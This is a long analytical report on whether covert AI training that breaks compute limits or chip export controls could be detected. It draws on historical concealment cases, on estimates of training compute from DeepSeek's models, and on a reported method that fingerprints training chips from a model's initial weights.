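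Theranos is a harder case for anyone who doubts that products give concealment away, because a customer could have caught the deception. The company claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, and from 2013 it sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies. In October 2015, John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's own device handled only a small fraction of the tests and that employees doubted its accuracy. A sceptical pathologist had pointed him to the company, and former employees supplied most of the evidence. One of them also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, whose inspectors found serious deficiencies.

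The inaccuracy of Theranos's tests could be detected from their results. Anyone could have had blood taken at Theranos and at an ordinary laboratory on the same day and compared the results, as Carreyrou did for his reporting. Researchers in New York did this systematically with 60 healthy volunteers and found that Theranos reported values outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as its competitors did. They published in 2016, after the scandal had broken. Some doctors had already noticed strange results, but ordinary laboratories also disagree with each other, and most patients had no second result for comparison. A printed result contained no sign of which machine had produced it, so the results could not reveal that Theranos ran most of its tests on conventional machines.

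These three cases were chosen because customers failed to detect the concealment, so they can't show how often that happens. They do show that putting a product on sale isn't enough to expose a concealment. Daihatsu's and Ranbaxy's customers mostly lacked one of the conditions that exposed Volkswagen, a measurement that would have revealed the violation. Theranos's customers could have made such a measurement, but hardly any had a reason to pay for the same blood test twice.

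### The cases that are missing from the list

Suppose a historian lists 35 corporate concealments that eventually came out, of which 30 are concealed products and five are concealed production. (The numbers are invented.) Because the list leaves out every concealment that succeeded, it can't show that products give companies away and factories don't. At least two very different worlds could have produced the same list.

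| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Product violations committed | 50 | 86 |
| Product violations exposed | 30 (60%) | 30 (35%) |
| Production violations committed | 50 | 14 |
| Production violations exposed | 5 (10%) | 5 (36%) |

A historian could see the same 35 cases in either of two worlds. In World A, a violation hidden in production has a 10% chance of coming out, while one carried in a product has a 60% chance. In World B, the two chances are practically equal, and product cases dominate the list only because companies commit more product violations.

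The list shows how likely an exposed case is to involve a product, which is 30 out of 35, or 86%. The argument about covert training needs the reverse, namely how likely a product case is to be exposed. Getting from one to the other requires the number of violations that companies committed:

$$\frac{\text{exposure rate for products}}{\text{exposure rate for production}} = \frac{30}{5} \times \frac{\text{production violations committed}}{\text{product violations committed}}$$

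The result is 6 in World A and about 1 in World B. With the same list, it would fall below 1 if companies had committed 300 product violations and only 10 production violations. Production violations would then have been five times as likely as product violations to be exposed.

Knowing the overall rate of detection doesn't help, because even a reliable average is compatible with a large difference between the two kinds of violation, or with none. In both worlds, 35 of the 100 violations came out, which is close to the 33% that Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated for corporate fraud.

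The result also depends on how the historian sorts the cases. Daihatsu, Ranbaxy and Theranos would probably all count as product cases, although it was mainly insiders who exposed them. Suppose that product tests exposed only 10 of the 30 product cases, and that employees, journalists or inspectors exposed the other 20 by other means. In World A, product tests would then have caught 20% of product violations, and the other means 40%. A developer that never releases its model escapes only detection by product tests.

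### What could tell the two worlds apart

None of the fraud and cartel studies above separates violations in a product from violations in its production, though several of their methods could do so with the right data.

If a sudden increase in scrutiny, like the one after Andersen's collapse, exposed every case, known product cases in World A would rise from 30 to 50 and known production cases from 5 to 50, a tenfold increase. In World B, both would rise nearly threefold. Real scrutiny never exposes everything, but a much steeper rise in production cases than in product cases would still be evidence for World A, provided investigators had looked equally hard for both.

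Random inspections are more direct. Tax authorities audit random samples of returns to learn how much evasion their usual methods miss, and a regulator could inspect companies in the same way. If inspectors found 20 violations, we would expect about 10 to be in production in World A and about 3 in World B, so even a sample that small would usually show which world we are in. But inspectors might miss hidden production for the same reasons as everyone else, which would make World A look like World B.

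Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If 10 of the next 50 fish caught are marked, then about a fifth of all the fish are marked, and the lake holds about 500. Ormosi applied a more elaborate version to 492 companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels, 94 of them more than once. A company caught in 1990 and again in 1998 could presumably have been caught in between, so the years when it wasn't caught help in estimating the chance of detection. He estimated that chance at below 20% in all but three of the years he studied, and often below 10%.

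Ormosi treats these figures as an upper bound, because companies that the Commission never caught are presumably harder to catch. The figures could also be too low, because a company may have stopped colluding for some of the years between captures, leaving nothing to detect. The method could in principle give separate rates for product and production violations, but it depends on repeat offenders, and none are on record for covert training.

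Harrington and Wei note that if the members of every failing cartel rushed to confess in return for leniency, the discovered cartels would be the whole population and the selection problem would disappear. They also mention that Austria, Finland and several other European countries once allowed cartels but required them to register. The registers give historians something like a full list, though these cartels were lawful and had less reason to hide.

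Outsiders can estimate the total for some kinds of production even if nobody confesses or is caught. If factories release a gas that stays in the atmosphere, scientists can measure how much has accumulated and compare it with what companies and governments have declared.

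## What has exposed hidden production when nobody could test the output?

In 2018 scientists used this method to show that somebody was still making CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas. They relied on long records of how much of the gas was in the air, without a factory, seller or sample to examine. Foul smells, export orders, internet addresses and heat seen from an aircraft have exposed other hidden production. Some sign was usually available early, but proving the production often took years and usually also required an informant, a confession or an accident.

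### A gas that should have been disappearing

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to expand plastic foam, mainly to insulate refrigerators and buildings. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end its production by 2010, and they reported close to zero production from 2006 on. Old foam keeps leaking the gas, so emissions could not stop at once. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, cite an estimate that existing products still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. But if no factory was adding to that stock, the leaks should have shrunk every year.

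Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys the gas, so a year's emissions must equal the change in the amount in the air plus whatever the sunlight destroyed:

$$E = \frac{\Delta B}{\Delta t} + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

E is emissions per year, B is the amount in the atmosphere, and τ is the average lifetime of the gas, which the paper takes to be 57.5 years. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration averaged about 245 parts per trillion and fell by 2.1 a year. Destruction alone would have lowered it by 245/57.5, or about 4.3 a year, so emissions must have added about 2.2. One part per trillion is roughly 24,000 tonnes of CFC-11, which gives emissions of a little over 50,000 tonnes a year. Montzka and colleagues got 54,000 with a more detailed model.

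The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed after 2012, and from mid-2015 to mid-2017 its concentration fell by only 1.0 part per trillion a year. The researchers estimated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, which was 13,000 (± 5,000) more than before the slowdown. Without illegal production, emissions would have fallen.

They then considered innocent explanations. A change in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have slowed the destruction of the gas, and their simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But none of the simulations could reproduce a 50% widening in the gap between the hemispheres without extra emissions, which raise the concentration first in the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is. Old foam could explain the rise only if it was leaking at twice its earlier rate. If the demolition of old buildings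 was releasing the gas, emissions should also have risen first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, but American emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. Some chemical plants might make CFC-11 by accident, though probably not much. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported.

Scientists had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as reported production ended and the foam ran out, but it stayed constant. Montzka and colleagues call this a gap in the understanding of where the gas comes from and where it goes, and it may be only that. But a violation that grew slowly could also be mistaken for an error in the forecast.

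### From the whole planet to two provinces

The first clue to the location came from air samples taken at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives polluted air from Asia in autumn. Two other industrial gases had risen and fallen together in the autumn samples since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. The researchers traced the winds back from the samples with high readings to eastern Asia.

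Narrowing down the source required stations near it. Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan measure the gas frequently enough to catch individual plumes of pollution. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that they used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which emissions would best reproduce the readings. According to *In Depth* (2019), a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, four different models all showed the largest changes in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40% to 60% of the global increase. With so few stations, the researchers could not locate the emissions more precisely than by province. They also could not locate the rest of the global increase, which may have come from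 places the stations did not cover.

The Chinese government disputed the scale, though its environment ministry accepted that underground factories existed. Yao Bo, a scientist whom the ministry put forward, told Caixin that the estimate could be wrong by nearly half. The researchers had already given a similar margin, 3,000 tonnes in either direction. Hu Jianxin of Peking University had a better objection to the amount. If a tenth of the gas escapes when a factory makes foam, 7,000 tonnes of emissions imply about 70,000 tonnes of use. China's entire quota for the main legal alternative was just over 60,000 tonnes, so it was unclear who was buying so much CFC-11. The objection is weaker if small workshops let more than a tenth escape, which seems plausible but would be difficult to check.

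### From provinces to factories

By the time the regional study appeared in May 2019, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already found users of the gas by asking them. EIA started work as soon as Montzka and colleagues published, and contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), published less than two months after the scientific paper, argued that the use these companies described could explain most of the extra emissions. Finding the producers was harder. Traders told EIA that some companies made the gas themselves, while others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations.

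Reporters also obtained an admission. In The New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China*, the owner of a refrigerator factory in the Shandong town of Xingfu said he and his neighbours had chosen the cheaper foaming agent because "that's how we survived". Officials walked in during the interview and closed his factory.

The people who bought the chemical to make foam therefore knew what it was. Anyone who bought one of their refrigerators had no practical way of knowing, because foam made with CFC-11 looks like any other foam. A laboratory could have told the difference. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reports that when EIA had foam from three Chinese companies tested later in 2018, every sample contained the gas. The evidence had been reaching the public for years inside finished goods, but nobody had thought of cutting up a new refrigerator to look for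 it until the atmospheric records gave them a reason to.

Local officials had known about some of the production for much longer. The New York Times describes a Shandong plant, closed in 2012, that had made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in 11 months and dumped toxic waste that killed the stock of nearby fish farms. By 2015 the province had shut 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical, and in 2016 one of its environment offices wrote of "quite vigorous illegal production". Officials had treated each case as a separate local crime, and none of this had led the parties to the treaty to conclude that they had a global problem. Only the atmospheric measurements showed that the cases might add up to one.

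After the exposure, Chinese authorities investigated 19 foam companies, according to a letter from the Chinese embassy in London quoted in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. They found no CFC use at 12, detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating the other six. Earlier, 18 of 21 companies had admitted using CFC-11. Advance warning may explain part of the difference, since staff at a factory in Hebei had told EIA that they received tips about inspections and hid their materials.

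UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the Chinese government's own account, describes three hidden plants. One was behind a seafood workshop, and the other two were in idle buildings belonging to a machinery company and a resin maker. Inspectors found a total of about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at two of them. That is tiny compared with the emissions, but the stock on the day of a raid is a poor guide to output. The Shandong plant had made about 100 tons a month. A national campaign in 2018 covered 1,172 companies and led to fines for six.

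The ministry also monitored production of the main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, and this may have mattered more than the raids. Only 16 companies in the country produced it, as a by-product. From June 2019, inspectors were at all of them every day, and the ministry ordered them to install meters that reported their output continuously. Meanwhile, manufacturers of a legal refrigerant offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal producers.

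NOAA, the American agency where Montzka works, reports in *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Emissions from eastern China returned to about 5,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 less than in 2014–2017. NOAA (2021) attributes 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global decline to the region.

Emissions from eastern China began to fall after 2017, and the government announced tighter controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018, four months before the paper appeared. Provincial crackdowns had probably started the decline, and the publicity then made it steeper. Unlike inspectors, the scientists were able to measure whether the campaign was working without finding the factories, most of which may never have been identified.

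### A factory for Hong Kong that went up in Libya

In the second half of the 1980s, Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, secretly helped Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli. The company's papers described a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong called Pharma 150, and Libya also said that the plant made medicines. The gas was for the Libyan armed forces, so no customer would examine it, and such a plant may release nothing into the air that a distant monitoring station can measure.

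American officials could see the site on satellite images and began to voice their suspicions publicly at the end of 1987. But the images could not confirm those suspicions, because a mustard gas plant uses much of the same equipment as a pesticide or drug plant. The purchases revealed the link to Germany, as did intercepted telephone calls, according to press reports at the time. After an accident at the plant in 1988, the Libyans apparently called Imhausen for advice.

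On 1 January 1989 the *New York Times* named the company. Its head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, denied any involvement, and the German government at first said it had no evidence against him. Within weeks the government had to admit to parliament that it had been receiving warnings for years, including one in 1985 that mentioned Imhausen. Prosecutors then obtained documents from Salzgitter, a state-owned company that had drawn up plans for the supposed Hong Kong project. Hippenstiel-Imhausen confessed at his trial, and in June 1990 a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

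So foreign governments were fairly sure of the plant's location and purpose well before anyone could prove who had supplied it. They were less accurate about its output. American officials had estimated around 100 tonnes of chemical agents, but when Libya gave up its weapons and declared its stocks in 2004, it reported about 25 tonnes of mustard gas.

Germany failed to act mostly because it had little motive. It was warned in 1985, four years before the newspaper report, but acting on the warning would have meant investigating a respectable exporter based on secret intelligence from abroad. Within weeks of the report, public embarrassment had given Germany a reason to act.

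### The smell at Kamikuishiki

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect with thousands of followers, a large income and a group of trained scientists. From 1993 it built a plant for sarin, a nerve gas, in a building called Satyan 7 near the village of Kamikuishiki, at the foot of Mount Fuji. It bought the chemicals through companies it had set up for the purpose. It planned to make tonnes of the gas but only ever made kilograms.

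In June 1994 members of the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people within days. The police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Less than two weeks after the attack, villagers in Kamikuishiki complained of a foul smell from the sect's buildings, and plants nearby turned brown. The police took soil samples.

The soil was good evidence because sarin, though it breaks down quickly in damp ground, leaves behind isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which has hardly any other source. In November the national police laboratory found residues of this kind in the samples. Meanwhile, detectives tracing sales of the ingredients had come across the sect's front companies. By the end of 1994 the police had a site, a chemical trace that matched the Matsumoto attack and a list of purchases.

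They did not search the site until 22 March 1995, because making sarin was not then a crime in Japan, religious organisations had strong legal protection, and the case was spread over several regional police forces that did not cooperate well. On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the discovery in the soil. The sect responded by dismantling much of the plant, destroying most of its chemicals and hiding the remaining equipment behind a makeshift shrine. But it kept some of an ingredient that was one step away from becoming sarin. When its leaders learned that a raid was coming, they had the sarin made in a hurry, and on 20 March their followers released it in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and thousands needed treatment.

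This case had the clearest physical evidence of any here, and the police had it four months before the attack. They lacked a law that let them act on a strong suspicion, and nobody had the job of combining the evidence from different places. More sensitive instruments would have made no difference. The newspaper report also did harm, because the sect learned from it what the police knew before the police were ready to move. In the Imhausen affair, by contrast, publicity had forced a reluctant government to act.

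### Hidden computing: Bitcoin mining after the Chinese ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest match to covert training, because the forbidden activity is itself computing. Miners use specialised machines to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Whoever solves it may add the next batch of transactions to a public ledger and receives new coins. The ledger shows how much computing must be going into mining worldwide, but a coin mined in Sichuan is indistinguishable from one mined in Texas, so examining coins is useless for enforcing a national ban.

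China had been home to most of the world's Bitcoin mining. In May 2021 the central government announced a crackdown, and in September it extended this into a general ban. The best-known estimates of the effect come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre. Most miners combine their efforts in pools, and some pools inferred their members' approximate locations from internet addresses and shared these locations with the centre. By this measure, China's share was 44% in May 2021 and zero in July and August. It was back at 22% in September and still 21% in January 2022.

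Nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in a month. The centre thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign internet connections during the summer and then become less careful. If so, the zero was an error, and the best available measure had missed the whole underground industry for two months. The later figures may be wrong too, because they rest on a minority of the world's miners and on internet addresses that anyone can disguise. Still, few miners elsewhere would have had a reason to pretend to be in China, so 21% is more likely to be too low than too high, provided the pools in the sample were typical. In November 2025, Reuters cited an industry estimate that China's share was still about 14%.

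The scale of this is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect hidden computing. The centre estimated that the whole network used roughly 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year around that time, an average of about 11 gigawatts. A fifth of that is more than two gigawatts, or the output of two large nuclear reactors, and it was being used in a country whose government had banned the activity and controlled the electricity grid.

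Officials found individual sites in several ways. Inner Mongolia opened a telephone tip line in May 2021. Grid companies looked for customers with high and unusually constant demand. In the autumn, Jiangsu province scanned internet traffic for connections to mining pools and reported more than 4,000 addresses, about a fifth of them at public institutions. Some miners told CNBC that they had responded by splitting their machines among several small sites, and by taking power directly from small hydroelectric stations so that the grid companies would not see it.

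Some cryptocurrency miners had official protection. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, Jiangxi, supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020, and he had officials disguise this in the statistics. Party investigators exposed him in 2021, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Most of his involvement came before China banned cryptocurrency mining, but the case shows that the people who keep electricity records may help conceal the production.

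The comparison with AI has two weak points. Mining machines hardly need to communicate with each other, so an owner can divide 10,000 of them among 100 barns without losing much. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so they are much harder to scatter, which helps the authorities. But a miner has to stay in contact with the outside world to be paid, and the Cambridge researchers and the officials in Jiangsu relied on this contact. A developer who trains a model for its own use needs no such connection and would be harder to detect in this way.

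### Heat over Memphis

The location of xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, was publicly known, but the power plant beside it was in dispute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened the site in 2024, before the local grid could supply enough electricity, and brought in gas turbines on trailers to make up the difference. In January 2025 it applied to the county health department for a permit to run 15 of them.

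The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, had aerial photographs taken and counted 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of more than 400 megawatts. The city's mayor, Paul Young, replied that only 15 were running and that the company was storing the rest. Ordinary photographs could not show which turbines were running. In April the law center published thermal images that showed 33 of them giving off heat.

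The images disproved the claim that most of the turbines were idle, at least during the flight. They could not show how long each one had been running or whether the company needed a permit for it. xAI and the county regarded the turbines as temporary, and the health department held that temporary equipment needed no permit if it stayed in one place for less than 364 days. The company said that it complied with the law and would fit the permanent turbines with modern pollution controls. The law center replied that federal law contained no such exemption for turbines of this size, and in June it announced on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP that it intended to sue.

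In July 2025 the county granted the permit for 15 turbines, and by then xAI had begun to remove others. No court had decided whether the earlier operation was illegal. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued new rules for gas turbines. The company's critics and much of the press took them as a rejection of the exemption for temporary turbines, but the rules were general and not a judgment against xAI. Outsiders had established the physical facts in one flight, but the parties were still arguing about their legal meaning months later.

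The method also required knowing where to point the camera. Whether satellites could find an undeclared data center depends on its size.

### How a state kept its secret longer

Private companies and sects can't confiscate hospital records or close a city to foreigners. The Soviet Union could do both, and its biological weapons programme gives an idea of how much longer a secret can last with a government behind it. (A government might also be the one hiding a training run.)

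On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released a small amount of anthrax spores. At least 66 people died in the following weeks. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons, and its officials blamed meat from infected animals. Reports from emigrants reached the West within months, and in 1980 the American government publicly said it suspected an accident at a weapons plant. American intelligence had already been watching the compound.

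The official explanation persisted anyway, because anthrax does occur naturally in the region and people do catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent years opposing biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible after talking to the doctors who presented it.

The proof came from inside the city. The security service had taken the hospital's records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden their notes and tissue samples. These showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, which hardly ever happens when people handle or eat bad meat. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city. They interviewed the families and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and animals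 had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published the map in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

The laboratory had been working for years before the accident caused an outbreak. If nothing had escaped, it would presumably have remained unnoticed, as other parts of the same programme did.

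### Six cases side by side

| Case | First trace | What settled the matter | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in China | Slower decline of the gas in the atmosphere | Admissions by foam makers, laboratory tests, raids | About 6 years from the rise in emissions to publication |
| Imhausen and Rabta | Purchases, satellite images, reported phone calls | Company documents and a confession | 5 years from an early warning to the conviction |
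| Aum Shinrikyo | Smell and dead plants | Residues in the soil, then a police raid | 8 months from the first complaints to the raid |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Internet addresses and electricity use | Inspections of single sites; nobody has settled the total | Months for a first estimate; mining continues |
| xAI's turbines | Photographs and heat | The images settled how many were hot, but not whether that was legal | Less than a year from the opening of the site to the thermal images |
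| Sverdlovsk | An outbreak of anthrax | Hidden tissue samples and a map of the victims | 15 years |

Nobody uncovered any of these activities by buying the output and testing it, partly because of how the cases were chosen. All six were exposed, so the list also leaves out any activity that stayed hidden. The cases still show that production without a testable product can leave other evidence. By-products such as gas, heat or soil residue mattered in most of them. Purchases helped to identify Imhausen and Aum Shinrikyo, accidents drew attention to Rabta and Sverdlovsk, and people with inside knowledge supplied much of the evidence that confirmed suspicions.

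The cases differ in what remained unknown once suspicion arose. With CFC-11 and Bitcoin, outsiders could estimate the total long before they could name the sites, because the atmosphere and the mining pools combine the contributions of many producers. With Rabta, Kamikuishiki, Sverdlovsk and Memphis, observers knew the place early on but argued about what was happening there. An authority looking for covert training could face either problem. A count of missing chips would show that hidden computing was possible but not where it was, while an inspector outside a known data center would not know what was running inside.

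The most discouraging part of the record is how slow investigations were. A frontier training run usually takes a few months. The Japanese police had a complaint, a site and a chemical trace within about five months, which was quick compared with the other cases, but they still acted too late. Closing a data center after the run has finished would leave the developer with the weights, which fit on a few disks.

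## Would selling the model show that its training broke the rules?

Selling a model would not usually show that its training broke a limit on compute. A buyer can learn a good deal about what the model can do, and sometimes which chips generated its initial weights, but not how much compute was used to train it. A developer that keeps such a model in-house therefore withholds less evidence from the authority than the Volkswagen case suggests.

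The amount of evidence also depends on how the developer sells the model. If customers can only send text to the company's computers and get text back, they never hold the weights and cannot count the parameters. A company that publishes its weights reveals far more. Anyone can download the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so they are a good test of how much outsiders can learn about training from a product.

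### Counting from size and data

The estimate of training compute from the first section, 6 × parameters × tokens, needs one refinement for DeepSeek's models. They consist of many sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters that count are the active ones, which take part in processing a given token. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the size of its training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

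$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a figure 18 times too high.

The result can be checked against the computing time that DeepSeek reported, which was 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours for the whole text. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but much the same speed of calculation. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have had to average about 340 trillion a second, or 35% of its rated speed in the 16-bit format. That is a believable figure for a large training run. (DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, in which the chip is faster, so the check is a loose one.)

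However, both the token count and the chip-hours come from DeepSeek. The published files confirm only the 37 billion active parameters. Under a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, a model of this size would reach the limit at about 4.5 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had been under such a ban and had claimed 4 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, its model would have looked legal, and nobody could have refuted the claim by counting anything in the weights. A developer that lied about the tokens would presumably adjust its reported chip-hours to match.

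The same goes for larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its training would cross a limit of 10^24 FLOP at 3.4 trillion tokens and a limit of 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion. The model's size alone doesn't show whether its training exceeded either limit.

The formula also covers only the run that produced the published weights. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a translated report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr describes a serious training failure at DeepSeek in mid-2025. If a developer abandons a run and restarts from scratch, the final weights contain no record of the abandoned run, even if that run exceeded the limit.

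### Working backwards from ability

An outsider who distrusts the token count could ask how much compute a model this capable ought to have needed. The usual approach is to compare it with an older model whose training compute is known. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the outsider has to allow for the time between the two models:

$$C_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{g^{\,t}}$$

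Here t is the gap in years and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60, partly, it seems, because people measure different things. The low figures mostly describe how much less compute it takes to predict text equally well. The high ones describe how much less compute later developers need to match an ability that has already been demonstrated, so they include gains from better data and from imitating the earlier model. Results calculated from the two ends of this range differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two.

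DeepSeek-V3 shows how inaccurate an estimate of training compute based on a model's ability can be. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. Llama has 11 times as many active parameters as V3, and Meta reported training it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. An outsider who assumed the two models were equally able and applied both rates for five months would have estimated V3's compute at between 6.5 × 10^24 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's own figures imply 3.3 × 10^24, which is below that range. Under a legal limit of 10^25 FLOP, the outsider would have suspected a developer that was well within the law, assuming that DeepSeek reported its token count honestly.

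One pair of models is weak evidence about the average rate, and Meta's model may have been unusually inefficient. But an authority would be judging individual models, which can be far from the average.

DeepSeek has since reported another large gain. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model of that name performs about as well as V4-Pro before post-training, with only 8 or 16 billion active parameters, depending on how it runs, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, the newer model would have needed between a sixth and a third of the compute. The comparison relies on DeepSeek's internal tests, and the company attributes some of the improvement to better selection of training data. A buyer who tested both models could confirm that they were equally capable, but would still not know how much data each had needed.

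The inference is more useful in extreme cases. If a company sold a model far more capable than anything achievable within the limit, even at the sixtyfold rate, the authority would have good grounds to investigate. But a developer that exceeded the limit by a factor of three or four could attribute the model's extra capability to its engineers' work.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek's models?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and whether DeepSeek used forbidden ones has been in dispute since before V4 came out. Like a limit on training compute, this restriction concerns how a company made its model, and in this case the model is publicly available.

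In December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced generation. According to the report, smugglers had dismantled the chips abroad and carried them into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reported that the company denied using Blackwell chips and named H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C instead, but gave no source for the denial.

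In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the US government knew. The government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model, according to the Reuters report carried in The Straits Times as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek did not respond. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

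DeepSeek released V4, which is adapted to Huawei's chips, in April, and Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they were banned, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. ChinaTalk judged that the model probably still relied on Nvidia. That fits the best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large models on them.

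So for several months anyone could download V4, but the public argument about its chips still rested on anonymous officials, company statements and informed guesses. Users of AI models are often in this position. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform and found no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of them.

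### A fingerprint in the starting values

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the first detailed technical evidence in an Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The report is about the random numbers that software puts into a model before training begins.

A computer generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. To save time, the software divides the job among many parallel workers on the chip, and the number of workers depends on the chip's design. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats a simplified example from the report, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same three numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone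 who can recover the seed and the spacing can work out what sort of chip generated the numbers.

Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive almost intact. For example, a model's vocabulary may include symbols that never occur in the training text, so training barely changes the weights reserved for them. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced surviving values. He then ran the ordinary software on real chips. A Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. An older H100 reproduced the surviving rows of DeepSeek-V3 but none of the selected V4-Flash rows.

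With that many combinations, some will match by luck. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations (sigma) above ordinary random variation. He links six models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies to Blackwell, and his strongest results for them range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so chance is not a serious explanation. It is more plausible that he misidentified the chip, because an AMD chip with half its processing units switched off can produce the same layout. For V4-Flash, DePue found 377 surviving values on which Nvidia and AMD chips would differ. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not run this check on the other five models, but he thinks AMD is very unlikely there too.

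DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it agreed with the developers every time. This is encouraging, but a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right in about one in 20 such tests. The method also misses some models. He recovered no such signature from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean different chips, different software or deliberate removal.

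Other people have only partly checked the work. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he does not name the researchers. By mid-November he had published code with data for five sets of weights, but no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports no comment from the companies in the coverage it reviewed.

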